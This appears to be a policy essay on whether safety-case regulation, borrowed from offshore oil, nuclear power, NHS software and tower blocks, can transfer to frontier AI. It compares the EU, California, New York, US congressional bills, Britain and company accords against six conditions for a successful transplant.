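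Financial interests are a more direct problem, because many AI specialists own shares in the companies where they used to work. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with shares in a developer from leading an audit of it, and make other team members disclose theirs. They also want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The field changes so quickly that a specialist who waited two years would return with out-of-date skills. They suggest letting recent employees answer narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties. That is probably the best compromise, as long as the lead auditor knows enough to tell when the specialist is being too lenient with the developer.

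### How a regulator can lose what it knows

The NRC took decades to build its expertise, and it has recently lost some of its staff and much of its independence. In February 2025, an executive order had the White House budget office supervise its rule-making. Another, in May, required it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* adds that the NRC must consult the defence and energy departments on radiation limits, though the institute believes they lack relevant experience and have reasons to want faster approvals. In June, the president dismissed one of the five commissioners. By late summer, according to press reports, nearly 200 people had left the agency, which had fewer than 3,000 staff.

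*Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 2024 law requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be efficient as well as safe. Because of a Supreme Court decision the same summer, judges, not the agency, will decide what "efficient" means. Joslin and colleagues expect courts to ask for a cost-benefit analysis, which some extra safety margins might fail. The decision applies to other federal agencies too, so even if an American AI regulator had excellent scientists, a judge could still decide what an unclear phrase in its safety standard meant.

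Joslin and colleagues argue that a less independent NRC will not necessarily have accidents. They point out that the Environmental Protection Agency has always answered to the president and has saved many lives, while some independent agencies have failed. They are right that independence doesn't guarantee safety. But the NRC's remaining staff now have tighter deadlines and fewer experienced colleagues to ask, and a reviewer short of time is likely to check what is in an application and spend less time looking for what is missing.

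Nobody will know for years whether this has made reactors less safe. A replacement inspector can take up to two years to qualify, but the NRC can at least recruit from universities and the Navy, which have trained reactor specialists for decades. If an AI institute lost its 20 best people, it would have to look for replacements mainly at the companies it reviews.

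## Why do regulatory designs copied from elsewhere often fail?

People want to bring resident inspectors, a mutual insurer and the safety case itself to AI from other industries. Scholars call a rule or institution copied from one country or industry into another a transplant. Transplants often fail because governments copy the paperwork but not what made it work, such as an inspector with the power to refuse. Safety cases have been transplanted several times. They became established in Australia's offshore oil industry, but about 70% of digital systems in England's health service have none on record.

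### Do laws travel?

The legal historian Alan Watson thought that legal rules move easily between societies. In *Legal Transplants* (1974), he pointed out that most law in most places began somewhere else. Much of Europe adopted Roman law centuries after the western empire fell, when its societies were very different from Rome's. That could not have happened if a rule had to fit its society closely.

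Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer, replied the same year in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* that some rules can be moved as a mechanic moves a carburettor between cars, while others are more like a kidney, which the new body may reject. He thought the main cause of rejection was politics, meaning who holds power and which organised groups a rule affects. One of his examples was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which borrowed heavily from American labour law. Most unions refused to cooperate with it, and Parliament repealed it in 1974.

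Pierre Legrand went further in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997). He argued that a rule consists of words and the meaning that people in one legal culture give them, and that only the words can cross a border. This is too strong, since some borrowed rules plainly do work, but offshore safety illustrates his point. American regulations require oil companies to use engineering practices that reduce risks to "the lowest practicable level", according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The British phrase is almost the same, but the American one arrived without the court rulings that clarify the British duty. Courts have ruled on that kind of duty many times, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes in *Explaining “Safety Case”* (2012), so a company can find out fairly well what it requires.

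Teubner (1998) argues in *Legal Irritants* that a rule copied from another legal system acts as an irritant rather than a transplant. It sets off a series of unexpected changes in the existing arrangements, and the rule changes too. His example is a European directive that put the continental idea of "good faith" into British consumer contracts, where judges had no tradition of using it. On this view, copying a safety rule produces something new, which may be better or worse than the original.

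Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard examined this question using data from 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001; final version 2003). Ten of the countries had developed their formal legal systems mostly on their own, and 39 had received theirs from abroad. The researchers classed 11 of the 39 as receptive, because the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or its people already knew the basic principles. Japan, for example, spent years comparing French and German codes and left room for local custom. Colombia copied Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly. It dropped the rule that companies needed state approval, then brought it back decades later, when most other countries had relaxed theirs.

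They then compared how well legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995, using surveys on matters such as corruption and the efficiency of the courts. The receptive countries did about as well as the ten originals. The other 28 scored 0.7 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for the type of law they had received and whether they belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The way a country received its law mattered more to the quality of its institutions than where the law came from. The weaker institutions were associated with incomes per head about 60% lower.

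The finding fits Kahn-Freund's view better than Watson's, but it isn't conclusive. Berkowitz and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which countries counted as receptive, and the group includes places where European settlers brought their own law. Those countries had other advantages. Importing a whole legal system is also a much bigger change than importing one safety rule.

### Copying the look of an institution

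*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for governments in poor countries that copy the appearance of successful ones. Sociologists had already applied the idea to organisations, borrowing it from biology, where a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes gets some of the wasp's protection. A later chapter, also titled *Looking like a state* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock), describes the problem as "looks like" taking the place of "does". In the Solomon Islands, for example, a foreign aid mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing because magistrates seldom visited.

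Mimicry persists because an organisation can usually earn support faster by adopting what outsiders regard as best practice than by doing its job well. Pritchett and colleagues also describe "premature load bearing", in which reformers give a new institution more work than it can handle. The institution then fails, and people lose faith in the reform before anyone has had time to learn how to make it work.

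Copying can succeed when the thing copied works much the same everywhere, as a vaccine does. It is more likely to fail for jobs that need a lot of judgement and many dealings between people, such as teaching or settling land disputes. Reviewing a safety case is that kind of job. A government can quickly copy a safety case template, but it can't copy the experience an engineer needs to notice that nobody tested a valve.

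### American waters after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. In January 2011, the national commission that investigated the disaster recommended that the United States regulate offshore drilling with something like the North Sea's safety cases.

Weaver (2014), in *Offshore Safety in the Wake of the Macondo Disaster*, repeats the commission's finding that offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones between 2004 and 2009. OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US* reports that the commission also counted 79 losses of well control in the Gulf in ten years. The death rates are better evidence for European regulation in general than for safety cases, because Norway has its own system and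 falls and crane accidents also kill workers. Some oil executives also liked the British approach. John Crum of the oil company Apache told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety*, 2010) that it left an operator with "no excuse" after an accident, because the operator had written the plan itself.

By the time the commission reported, the government had already chosen a different approach. BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), a rule the offshore regulator issued that October, required every operator to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). The regulator had first raised the idea in 2006 and had a draft ready before the blowout. The rule required operators to follow practices that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, had written for voluntary use. These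 practices cover 13 subjects, including hazard analysis, training and the control of changes.

Most commenters on the draft wanted the system to stay voluntary. BOEMRE replied that this had been tried. In 1998, operators responsible for 98% of production said they had such a system, but by 2006 the figure was about 60%.

A SEMS contains much of what goes into a safety case, but the operator doesn't have to persuade anyone. If a company's hazard analysis leaves out a seal failure, an inspector in the North Sea could object before work starts, whereas in the Gulf, as the National Academies explain, the omission may not come to light until an audit, held every three years, or until the seal fails. The *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) Fact Sheet* describes a second rule that made those audits independent of the operator and gave workers more say, but still didn't require the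 regulator's approval.

Hopkins lists five features of a working safety case regime and thinks the United States had two: a system for managing hazards and some employee participation. It lacked a requirement to make the case to a regulator, a regulator competent to judge it, and a general legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

The lack of a capable regulator was probably the biggest practical obstacle. Weaver describes an agency whose inspectors had no formal training programme or exam before 2010. In 2009, it recorded 2,298 violations and documented follow-up inspections for only 50. Some companies went from one agency engineer to another, looking for one who would approve their request. Such an agency could have approved safety cases with little ability to judge them. The new regulator had more money and a clearer purpose, but its director said in 2012, "We will do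 very few audits ourselves," because he wanted companies to manage themselves.

Politics was the second obstacle. Hopkins thinks parts of the change would have required a divided Congress to pass a law, and that companies with an interest in the old system would have fought it. The White House budget office also expects agencies to show, preferably in numbers, that a new rule's benefits exceed its costs, which is very hard to do for rare disasters. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of a $20 billion spill. If such a spill would otherwise happen every 40 years, the rule saves an average of $250 million a year and passes. If it would happen every 200 years, the rule saves $50 million a year and fails. Twenty years without a spill would be unsurprising in either case, so that record wouldn't show which estimate is right.

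The law professor Rena Steinzor also objected to the British model in principle, in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011). The British trade union magazine Hazards quotes her calling safety cases "secret plans", which she thinks American regulation should not allow because the public ought to be able to read compliance documents. It also reports that the American oil lobby strongly supported safety cases, as a form of lightly monitored self-regulation. This support can be reconciled with the comments on the SEMS rule, since a company may be happy to write its own safety plan but much less happy for an official to reject it. Steinzor's worry was reasonable in the United States, where outsiders can usually read what a company files and sue if an agency fails to act on it. Keeping the safety case secret removes that check, and the American regulator was too weak to make up for the loss.

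Part of American offshore regulation already worked much like a safety case. A company that wants to produce oil in water deeper than 1,000 feet has to explain its design and safeguards in a Deepwater Operations Plan, which the regulator reviews and approves. The National Academies judge this process a notable success. It was developed locally for equipment that no existing rule covered, and the agency had engineers who understood the designs. It didn't apply to Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling an exploratory well rather than producing oil. To extend the approach to all offshore operations, the agency would need many more kinds of expert, and inspections lasting several days instead of one day or less.

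### The refinery at Richmond

On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapour surrounded 19 workers, who all escaped before or soon after it caught fire. About 15,000 local people sought medical help. In a draft report in December 2013, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents but can't make rules, proposed that California introduce safety cases for its refineries.

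The board never adopted that proposal. In January 2014, two of its three members voted to delay the report because they wanted more study of whether the system would suit California. The final version, released late that year, recommended strengthening the state's existing rules instead. California did so in 2017. Its refineries must now study how each process could damage the equipment, for example by corrosion, and consider safer designs before adding more safeguards. Workers have a larger role, including the authority to stop dangerous work. But a refinery doesn't need the state to accept a safety case before it operates.

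California's approach could be a failed transplant or a sensible adaptation. The state took several of the parts that made safety cases useful and fitted them to a system its inspectors knew, roughly as Japan did with the German code. But it left out the part that the industry would have found hardest to accept.

American law also makes it harder for regulators to act on a bad argument, as an earlier refinery case shows. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Four years later, the federal workplace safety agency proposed another $87 million in fines, partly because older pressure-relief valves did not meet an American Petroleum Institute standard. According to Hopkins, BP argued that the standard was only a "recommended practice" and that most refineries didn't follow it for existing valves.

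The agency couldn't easily fall back on the general duty in American workplace law, which covers hazards "likely to cause death or serious physical harm". A refinery has several layers of protection, so an accident remains unlikely even when one is missing. In Britain or Australia, the argument would have been about whether better valves were reasonably practicable, and BP would have found it harder to win on a technicality.

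### Safety cases in English hospitals

A regulatory design can also fail when it is copied between industries within one country. The study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that England's National Health Service (NHS) took the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and the railways. For software that hospitals use in caring for patients, the standard DCB0129 requires the supplier to make a safety case for the product, and DCB0160 requires each hospital to make its own for the way it will use the product. The hospital's safety case matters as much as the supplier's, because a well-designed prescribing system may still be dangerous on a ward where the wireless network keeps dropping out.

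Both standards have legal force. In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025) sent freedom of information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and regional boards in England, asking how many systems they had and how many had the required documents. 178 organisations reported 14,747 systems in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Some could not answer every question, so the shares below are based on somewhat smaller totals.

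| Documents on record | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Both safety cases | 17.3% |
| Supplier's only | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

No central body checks compliance, which is why nobody had produced these figures before and probably the main reason they are so bad. One organisation said it didn't ask suppliers for the document when buying software, since they ought to provide it anyway. Another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when they were being changed. Organisations also disagreed about what the standards cover. Three large trusts reported only three systems each, while at least one reported more than 1,000.

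A clinical safety officer, the clinician who has to carry out the assessment, typically qualifies after only 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. Oskrochi and colleagues also know of safety cases that are lightly edited templates or copies of another hospital's document. As Teubner might have predicted, the rule did change behaviour, but partly by leading people to produce documents that satisfy it without containing anything a nurse could learn about the ward.

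A missing document doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. Some hospitals may have done the work and lost the record, and a group representing safety officers has argued that software which has run for years without trouble is probably lower risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for a long time. A calculator doctors used to estimate heart disease risk gave some patients wrong scores for seven years, affecting up to 270,000 people. The study measured paperwork, not harm, so it can't settle how risky the other systems are. But 13 organisations, including one with 50 systems, reported both documents for everything they used, which shows that the rule is workable.

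### Safety cases for tower blocks

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), led a government review and recommended safety cases for high-rise housing. The Building Safety Act 2022 required them in England for occupied residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Whoever is responsible for the building has to assess the risks of fire and structural collapse, write a safety case report and register the building. A new Building Safety Regulator, initially part of HSE, can request the report and decide whether to issue a certificate.

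Unlike the NHS transplant, this one has a regulator, criminal penalties and a short, agreed list of hazards. It also had public support after Grenfell. But the regulator has a far bigger job than its North Sea counterpart, which dealt with a few hundred installations. The building regulator expected about 12,500 buildings and planned to call them all in over five years from April 2024, or about ten every working day. It also had to approve building work on high-rises, and by 2025 applications for new blocks were often taking around three times the 12 weeks allowed. That looks like premature load bearing, although here the new institution had real powers.

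Rejecting a safety case also gives the regulator less leverage over a tower block than over an oil platform. An oil company can't operate its platform until its safety case is accepted, so it loses money while it writes a better one. When a tower block's safety case fails, the residents go on living there, because emptying the building would make hundreds of people homeless. The regulator can still order repairs or prosecute. Some of the people responsible for these buildings are also leaseholders who run a small management company in their spare time. They will probably have to buy their safety cases from consultants, and may not be able to tell a good one from a bad one.

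It is too early to judge the results. Registration figures are a poor measure of them, because an owner can register before anyone has read the safety case. The best measure would be how often the regulator's questions led to a repair the owner hadn't planned.

### Why Australia was different

Australia adopted safety cases for its offshore industry in the 1990s, following Britain's example after Piper Alpha. They didn't work well at first. State and territory governments enforced the rules, and a government review published in 2001 found their oversight inadequate and inconsistent. Australia kept safety cases but replaced these regulators in January 2005 with a single national authority, funded by industry levies, that employed specialists to judge the cases. It is an offence to run an offshore facility without a safety case that the regulator has accepted.

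In September 1998, an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in the state of Victoria killed two workers and cut off most of the state's gas for nearly two weeks. A royal commission found that Esso had never carried out a planned hazard study of the part of the plant that failed. Victoria required safety cases for its most dangerous onshore sites from 2000. About 50 sites had two years to obtain a licence, and the state set up a specialist unit to assess them.

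Australia began with several advantages. Its workplace safety laws already followed the British pattern, with a general duty to reduce risk, so engineers and judges understood what the new rules required. In Berkowitz and colleagues' terms, it was a receptive country. Hopkins adds that a government with a parliamentary majority can pass such a law more easily than an American president can. Australians had also seen what the rules were meant to prevent when the gas failure left much of Melbourne without hot showers, so the demand for change didn't come only from experts.

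The new system still had a gap, because the Northern Territory's government, not the national authority, was responsible for the safety of wells. In August 2009, a well at the Montara field, off the north-west coast, blew out and leaked oil for more than ten weeks. The official inquiry found the territory's oversight far too light, and Parliament then gave responsibility for wells to the national authority. Because of Montara, the Australian transplant can't be called a complete success, but the weakness was in an area where the competent regulator had no power.

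### What a transplant needs

The table sets four of these transfers against six conditions that seem to matter.

| Condition | Australia offshore, since 2005 | US offshore | NHS software | English high-rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator can reject the case | Yes | Only deepwater plans | No | Yes, but residents stay |
| Legal duty with a penalty | Yes | Yes, for breaking the SEMS rules | Duty, but nobody checks | Yes |
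| Agreed hazards and standards | Yes | Yes, many written by the industry | Disputed scope | Yes |
| People trained in the method | Yes | Too few | Very little training | Still being recruited |
| Voice for the workforce | Elected representatives | Yes, stronger since 2013 | Clinicians do the assessment | Residents consulted |
| Local demand | Strong | Weak in the industry | Weak | Strong |

The best-supported condition is a regulator that can reject a safety case. Australia changed its regulators but kept the same basic method, which is as close to an experiment as this subject offers. The NHS, by contrast, legally requires safety cases but has nobody to reject a bad one or notice when one is missing.

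A legal duty needs someone to enforce it. American offshore drilling law has long required companies to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, and its wording appears stricter than Britain's. Hopkins calls that provision a dead letter because nobody even suggested prosecuting BP under it after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout.

Agreed standards give a regulator grounds for refusal. British offshore inspectors once tried to judge precautions by putting a price on the lives they would save, but now rely more on whether the company follows good industry practice. That works only if the industry has a good practice to follow. The dispute over BP's valves shows how a company can exploit uncertainty about a standard's status, and the NHS figures show what happens when people can't agree which systems a rule covers.

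Both the people who prepare safety cases and the people who review them need adequate training. The NHS sends clinicians to assess complex software after a day or two of training, and the American offshore agency had inspectors who could check equipment such as valves but couldn't evaluate a safety argument. Hopkins thinks that safety case regulators must be able to talk to company experts as equals, and that governments must pay them much more than ordinary inspectors.

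The evidence on worker involvement is thinner. Workers know which alarms people ignore, so it makes sense to ask them, and the Nimrod's crews had not been asked. Britain's offshore regulator has a special inspection programme for worker involvement, according to the National Academies' *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (2018). The National Academies also credit part of the improvement in the Gulf since 2010 to rules that let workers stop a dangerous job. But that was a committee's judgement, and unions elsewhere complain that companies consult them only for show. No case here separates the effect of worker involvement from the effects of other changes.

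Local demand helps explain why Australia persisted after its first attempt disappointed, and why American operators let a voluntary system lapse. Demand isn't enough by itself, because few safety reforms have had more public support than the one after Grenfell. It also tends to fade. Hopkins warned in 2012 that the chance to change American offshore rules might soon pass, and more than a decade later the Gulf still has no general safety case requirement.

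A handful of cases can't show which of these conditions are essential. The conditions tend to occur together, since a government that cares enough to create a strong regulator usually passes a strong law as well. Most of the evidence is also about whether people followed the rule rather than whether fewer of them got hurt. A 2006 report for HSE on Britain's safety reports for chemical sites found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of major accidents, and said that none was expected because such accidents are too rare.

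These examples are more useful as a guide to how fast to introduce safety cases. Victoria started with about 50 sites and a dedicated unit. The NHS applied its standards to thousands of systems with no one in charge, and England made a new regulator responsible for 12,500 buildings. A government copying the approach would do better to begin with as many safety cases as its reviewers can read properly, and add more as it trains more reviewers.

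## Do the conditions for regulating AI safety cases exist yet?

The European Union comes closest to having the conditions that helped safety cases succeed in Australia's offshore industry. A developer that sells a frontier model there has to justify the model's risks in writing, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict or recall the model. California requires documents too but has no such power, and neither will New York when its law takes effect in January 2027. Politicians in Washington and London are still arguing about whether to create such a power.

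### Model reports in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that describes in more detail how to meet these duties. Companies don't have to sign it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Most of the leading American developers signed the chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused.

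Signatories send a safety and security model report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, at about the time they release a model. The developer has to explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine the explanation. The report is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. It has to cover at least four hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

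The standards are less specific than the list of hazards. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to using at least the state of the art in most cases, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This keeps the Code up to date, but a company could dispute what the state of the art is, as BP disputed the standard for its valves. Developers also choose their own thresholds for acceptable risk, so to reject a report, the AI Office would have to show that the company had failed to meet its own threshold or set it too high.

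The Code also requires independent evaluators to test the model. They should get enough access to rerun the developer's tests properly, including access to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts. The first exception makes sense for small updates. The second is more worrying because qualified people are scarce, and a company that offers evaluators little time or poor terms is more likely to find none.

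Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But unlike a North Sea oil company, the developer doesn't have to wait for anyone to accept its report, so it can earn money until the regulator finds a flaw and acts on it. If the developer has published the weights by then, a recall may be useless.

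The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this covers an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI was testing unreleased models.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played. No official has to approve the framework or the reports.

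The state's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't publish the documents, makes misleading claims about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Because companies write their own frameworks, penalizing them for breaking those frameworks gives them a reason to promise less.

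SB 53 covers internal deployment, which most companies' policies long neglected. Large developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The office can't veto that use. It mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes, so it would need specialists to notice a weak argument.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban and with it the power to refuse a release. The law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for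 repeat violations. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. The office could develop the expertise to judge safety cases, but it won't have the power to reject them.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would supply that power. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

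Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so an official would have fewer grounds for blocking a model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to do the testing. Those organisations' honesty would depend heavily on who chooses and pays them, as it did for the factory auditors in Gujarat.

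The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal deployment and release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if a model harmed outsiders by doing something unintended. CAISI, the American government's AI institute, could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

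They regard the delay as the draft's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, after developers had replaced their models several times. Some of the delay is unavoidable because CAISI has a small budget and can't match industry pay, and a regulator that starts work before it has hired anyone who can evaluate a safety case will probably approve bad ones.

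None of the three is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Companies often accept a duty to explain their decisions more readily than they accept an official with the power to block them.

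### Britain's missing regulator

Britain invented the safety case and has judges, engineers and inspectors who know how to use one. It also has a strong team of AI specialists at AISI, but no law on frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator. AISI depends on companies' cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, hearing about an incident, or getting its way when it disagrees with a company about safety.

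The committee's report, published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps. Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, no independent check on developers' safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no power to halt a deployment. Filling these four gaps would produce a regime much like the offshore one. The committee also wants controls on training and internal use, stronger safeguards before a company publishes a model's weights, and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. British courts have long experience of similar duties in workplaces.

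It is less clear who would read the safety cases. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain. AISI has the best-qualified staff, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that it should remain a technical body without regulatory powers. A company may well share less with a researcher who can also prosecute it. AISI could instead examine the evidence and leave the decision to a separate regulator, as long as the regulator employed enough experts to understand AISI's advice.

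The government is divided over how far regulation should go. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, possibly from inside the companies (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Six days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he fears that Britain could lose access to American and Chinese models if it acts alone.

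Reynolds has a point. Unlike an oil company, which can't move an oil field, an AI company can leave a country out of a launch, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some models from the EU. A British regulator would also have little power over training in California, where a dangerous model might do damage before anyone applied to sell it in Britain. But most big developers still sell in the EU, where the rules are stricter than Britain's. Their threat to stay out of Britain would probably be more credible if Britain adopted strict rules that no other country shares than if it matched the EU's.

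### What companies have promised

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, by Mascellino (2026), describes its four layers of oversight: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The design is reasonable and mostly resembles nuclear safety oversight, but it doesn't include a regulator. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

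The companies have since agreed to some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each is supposed to set up the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have any standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

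Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written two essays on pacing frontier AI development, but they don't bind his competitors or his successor. His promise of ongoing access for outside evaluators has at least led to a METR team at Anthropic. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, is vaguer. According to The Next Web, it includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" but no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

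### The six conditions

The table compares the main laws and proposals with the six conditions that seemed to matter when other industries and countries borrowed safety cases.

| | Power to reject | Legal duty and penalty | Agreed hazards and standards | Trained reviewers | Voice and protection for staff | Local demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, but only after release | Yes, fines up to 3% of turnover | Hazards agreed, thresholds left to developers | Some, still too few | Legal protection since August 2026 | Mixed |
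| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, up to $1 million a violation | Catastrophe defined, standards left to developers | None required | Protection and an anonymous channel | Enough for disclosure |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Yes, up to $3 million for repeat violations | Much like California | New office | General employment law | Enough for disclosure |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes | If passed, with liability for harm | Government would set them | Government would have to hire them | Left to other bills | Public support, one Republican backer |
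| MONITOR Act | Yes, before release | If passed | Regulator would set up evaluations | Independent organisations | Left to other bills | Public support, no Republican backer |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for dangerous models | If passed | No binding federal standards | Independent organisations | Left to other bills | Public support, no Republican backer |
| UK committee's plan | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | AISI, if it keeps its staff | Recommended | MPs in favour, business secretary against |
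| White House accord | No | No | Companies to set their own | Auditors not yet in place | Not among the four layers | Companies prefer it to a law |

The evidence was strongest for the power to reject a safety case. The EU has only a weaker version of this power, which applies after a model's release. Congress could create a stronger one quickly if it wanted to. Agreed standards will take longer because they depend on unfinished research.

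The shortage of reviewers may be easier to solve than it looks, because there are few frontier developers. Suppose six companies each submitted four safety cases a year, and a team of ten spent two months on each. That comes to 480 person-months of work, or 40 full-time reviewers. AISI alone has more than twice that many technical staff. The estimate leaves out the continued checking that a changing model needs, but even with that a government wouldn't need thousands of reviewers. Still, 40 people with the right skills would be hard to recruit.

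Staff have the most protection in California and the EU. Elsewhere they often speak out only after they leave. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs in October that they had left over safety concerns, and that the MPs put this testimony to current representatives of the companies straight afterwards. The exchange was useful, but a regulator would want to hear from such people while they still worked at the companies and could see the evidence.

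Demand for regulation is currently strong. In September, consumer groups, AI safety organisations and the conservative Institute for Family Studies were among the signatories of a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). That week, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The summer's incidents clearly strengthened this demand, but public anger after Deepwater Horizon didn't lead to a general safety case requirement in American waters.

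### A drug agency for AI

The MONITOR Act would require a model to have government approval before release, much as a medicine needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, made a similar comparison on 5 December when she called for independent researchers to examine models before their commercial release.

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States usually tests it on a few people for safety, then on larger groups to find a dose, and then in trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA reviews the results and can refuse approval. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether a similar approval process would suit frontier models. They concluded that simply copying the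 FDA's process would work poorly, for four reasons.

First, an AI model is harder for a regulator to define than a drug, because a model changes when someone fine-tunes it or gives it new tools, while every pill in a batch contains the same molecule. Second, drug trials measure harms that occur often enough to count, but nobody can put a reliable probability on some of the harms from AI. Third, a bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, whereas a model can hurt people who have never used it. Finally, a drug has one sponsor to hold responsible, while several companies may train, adapt, host and sell an AI system.

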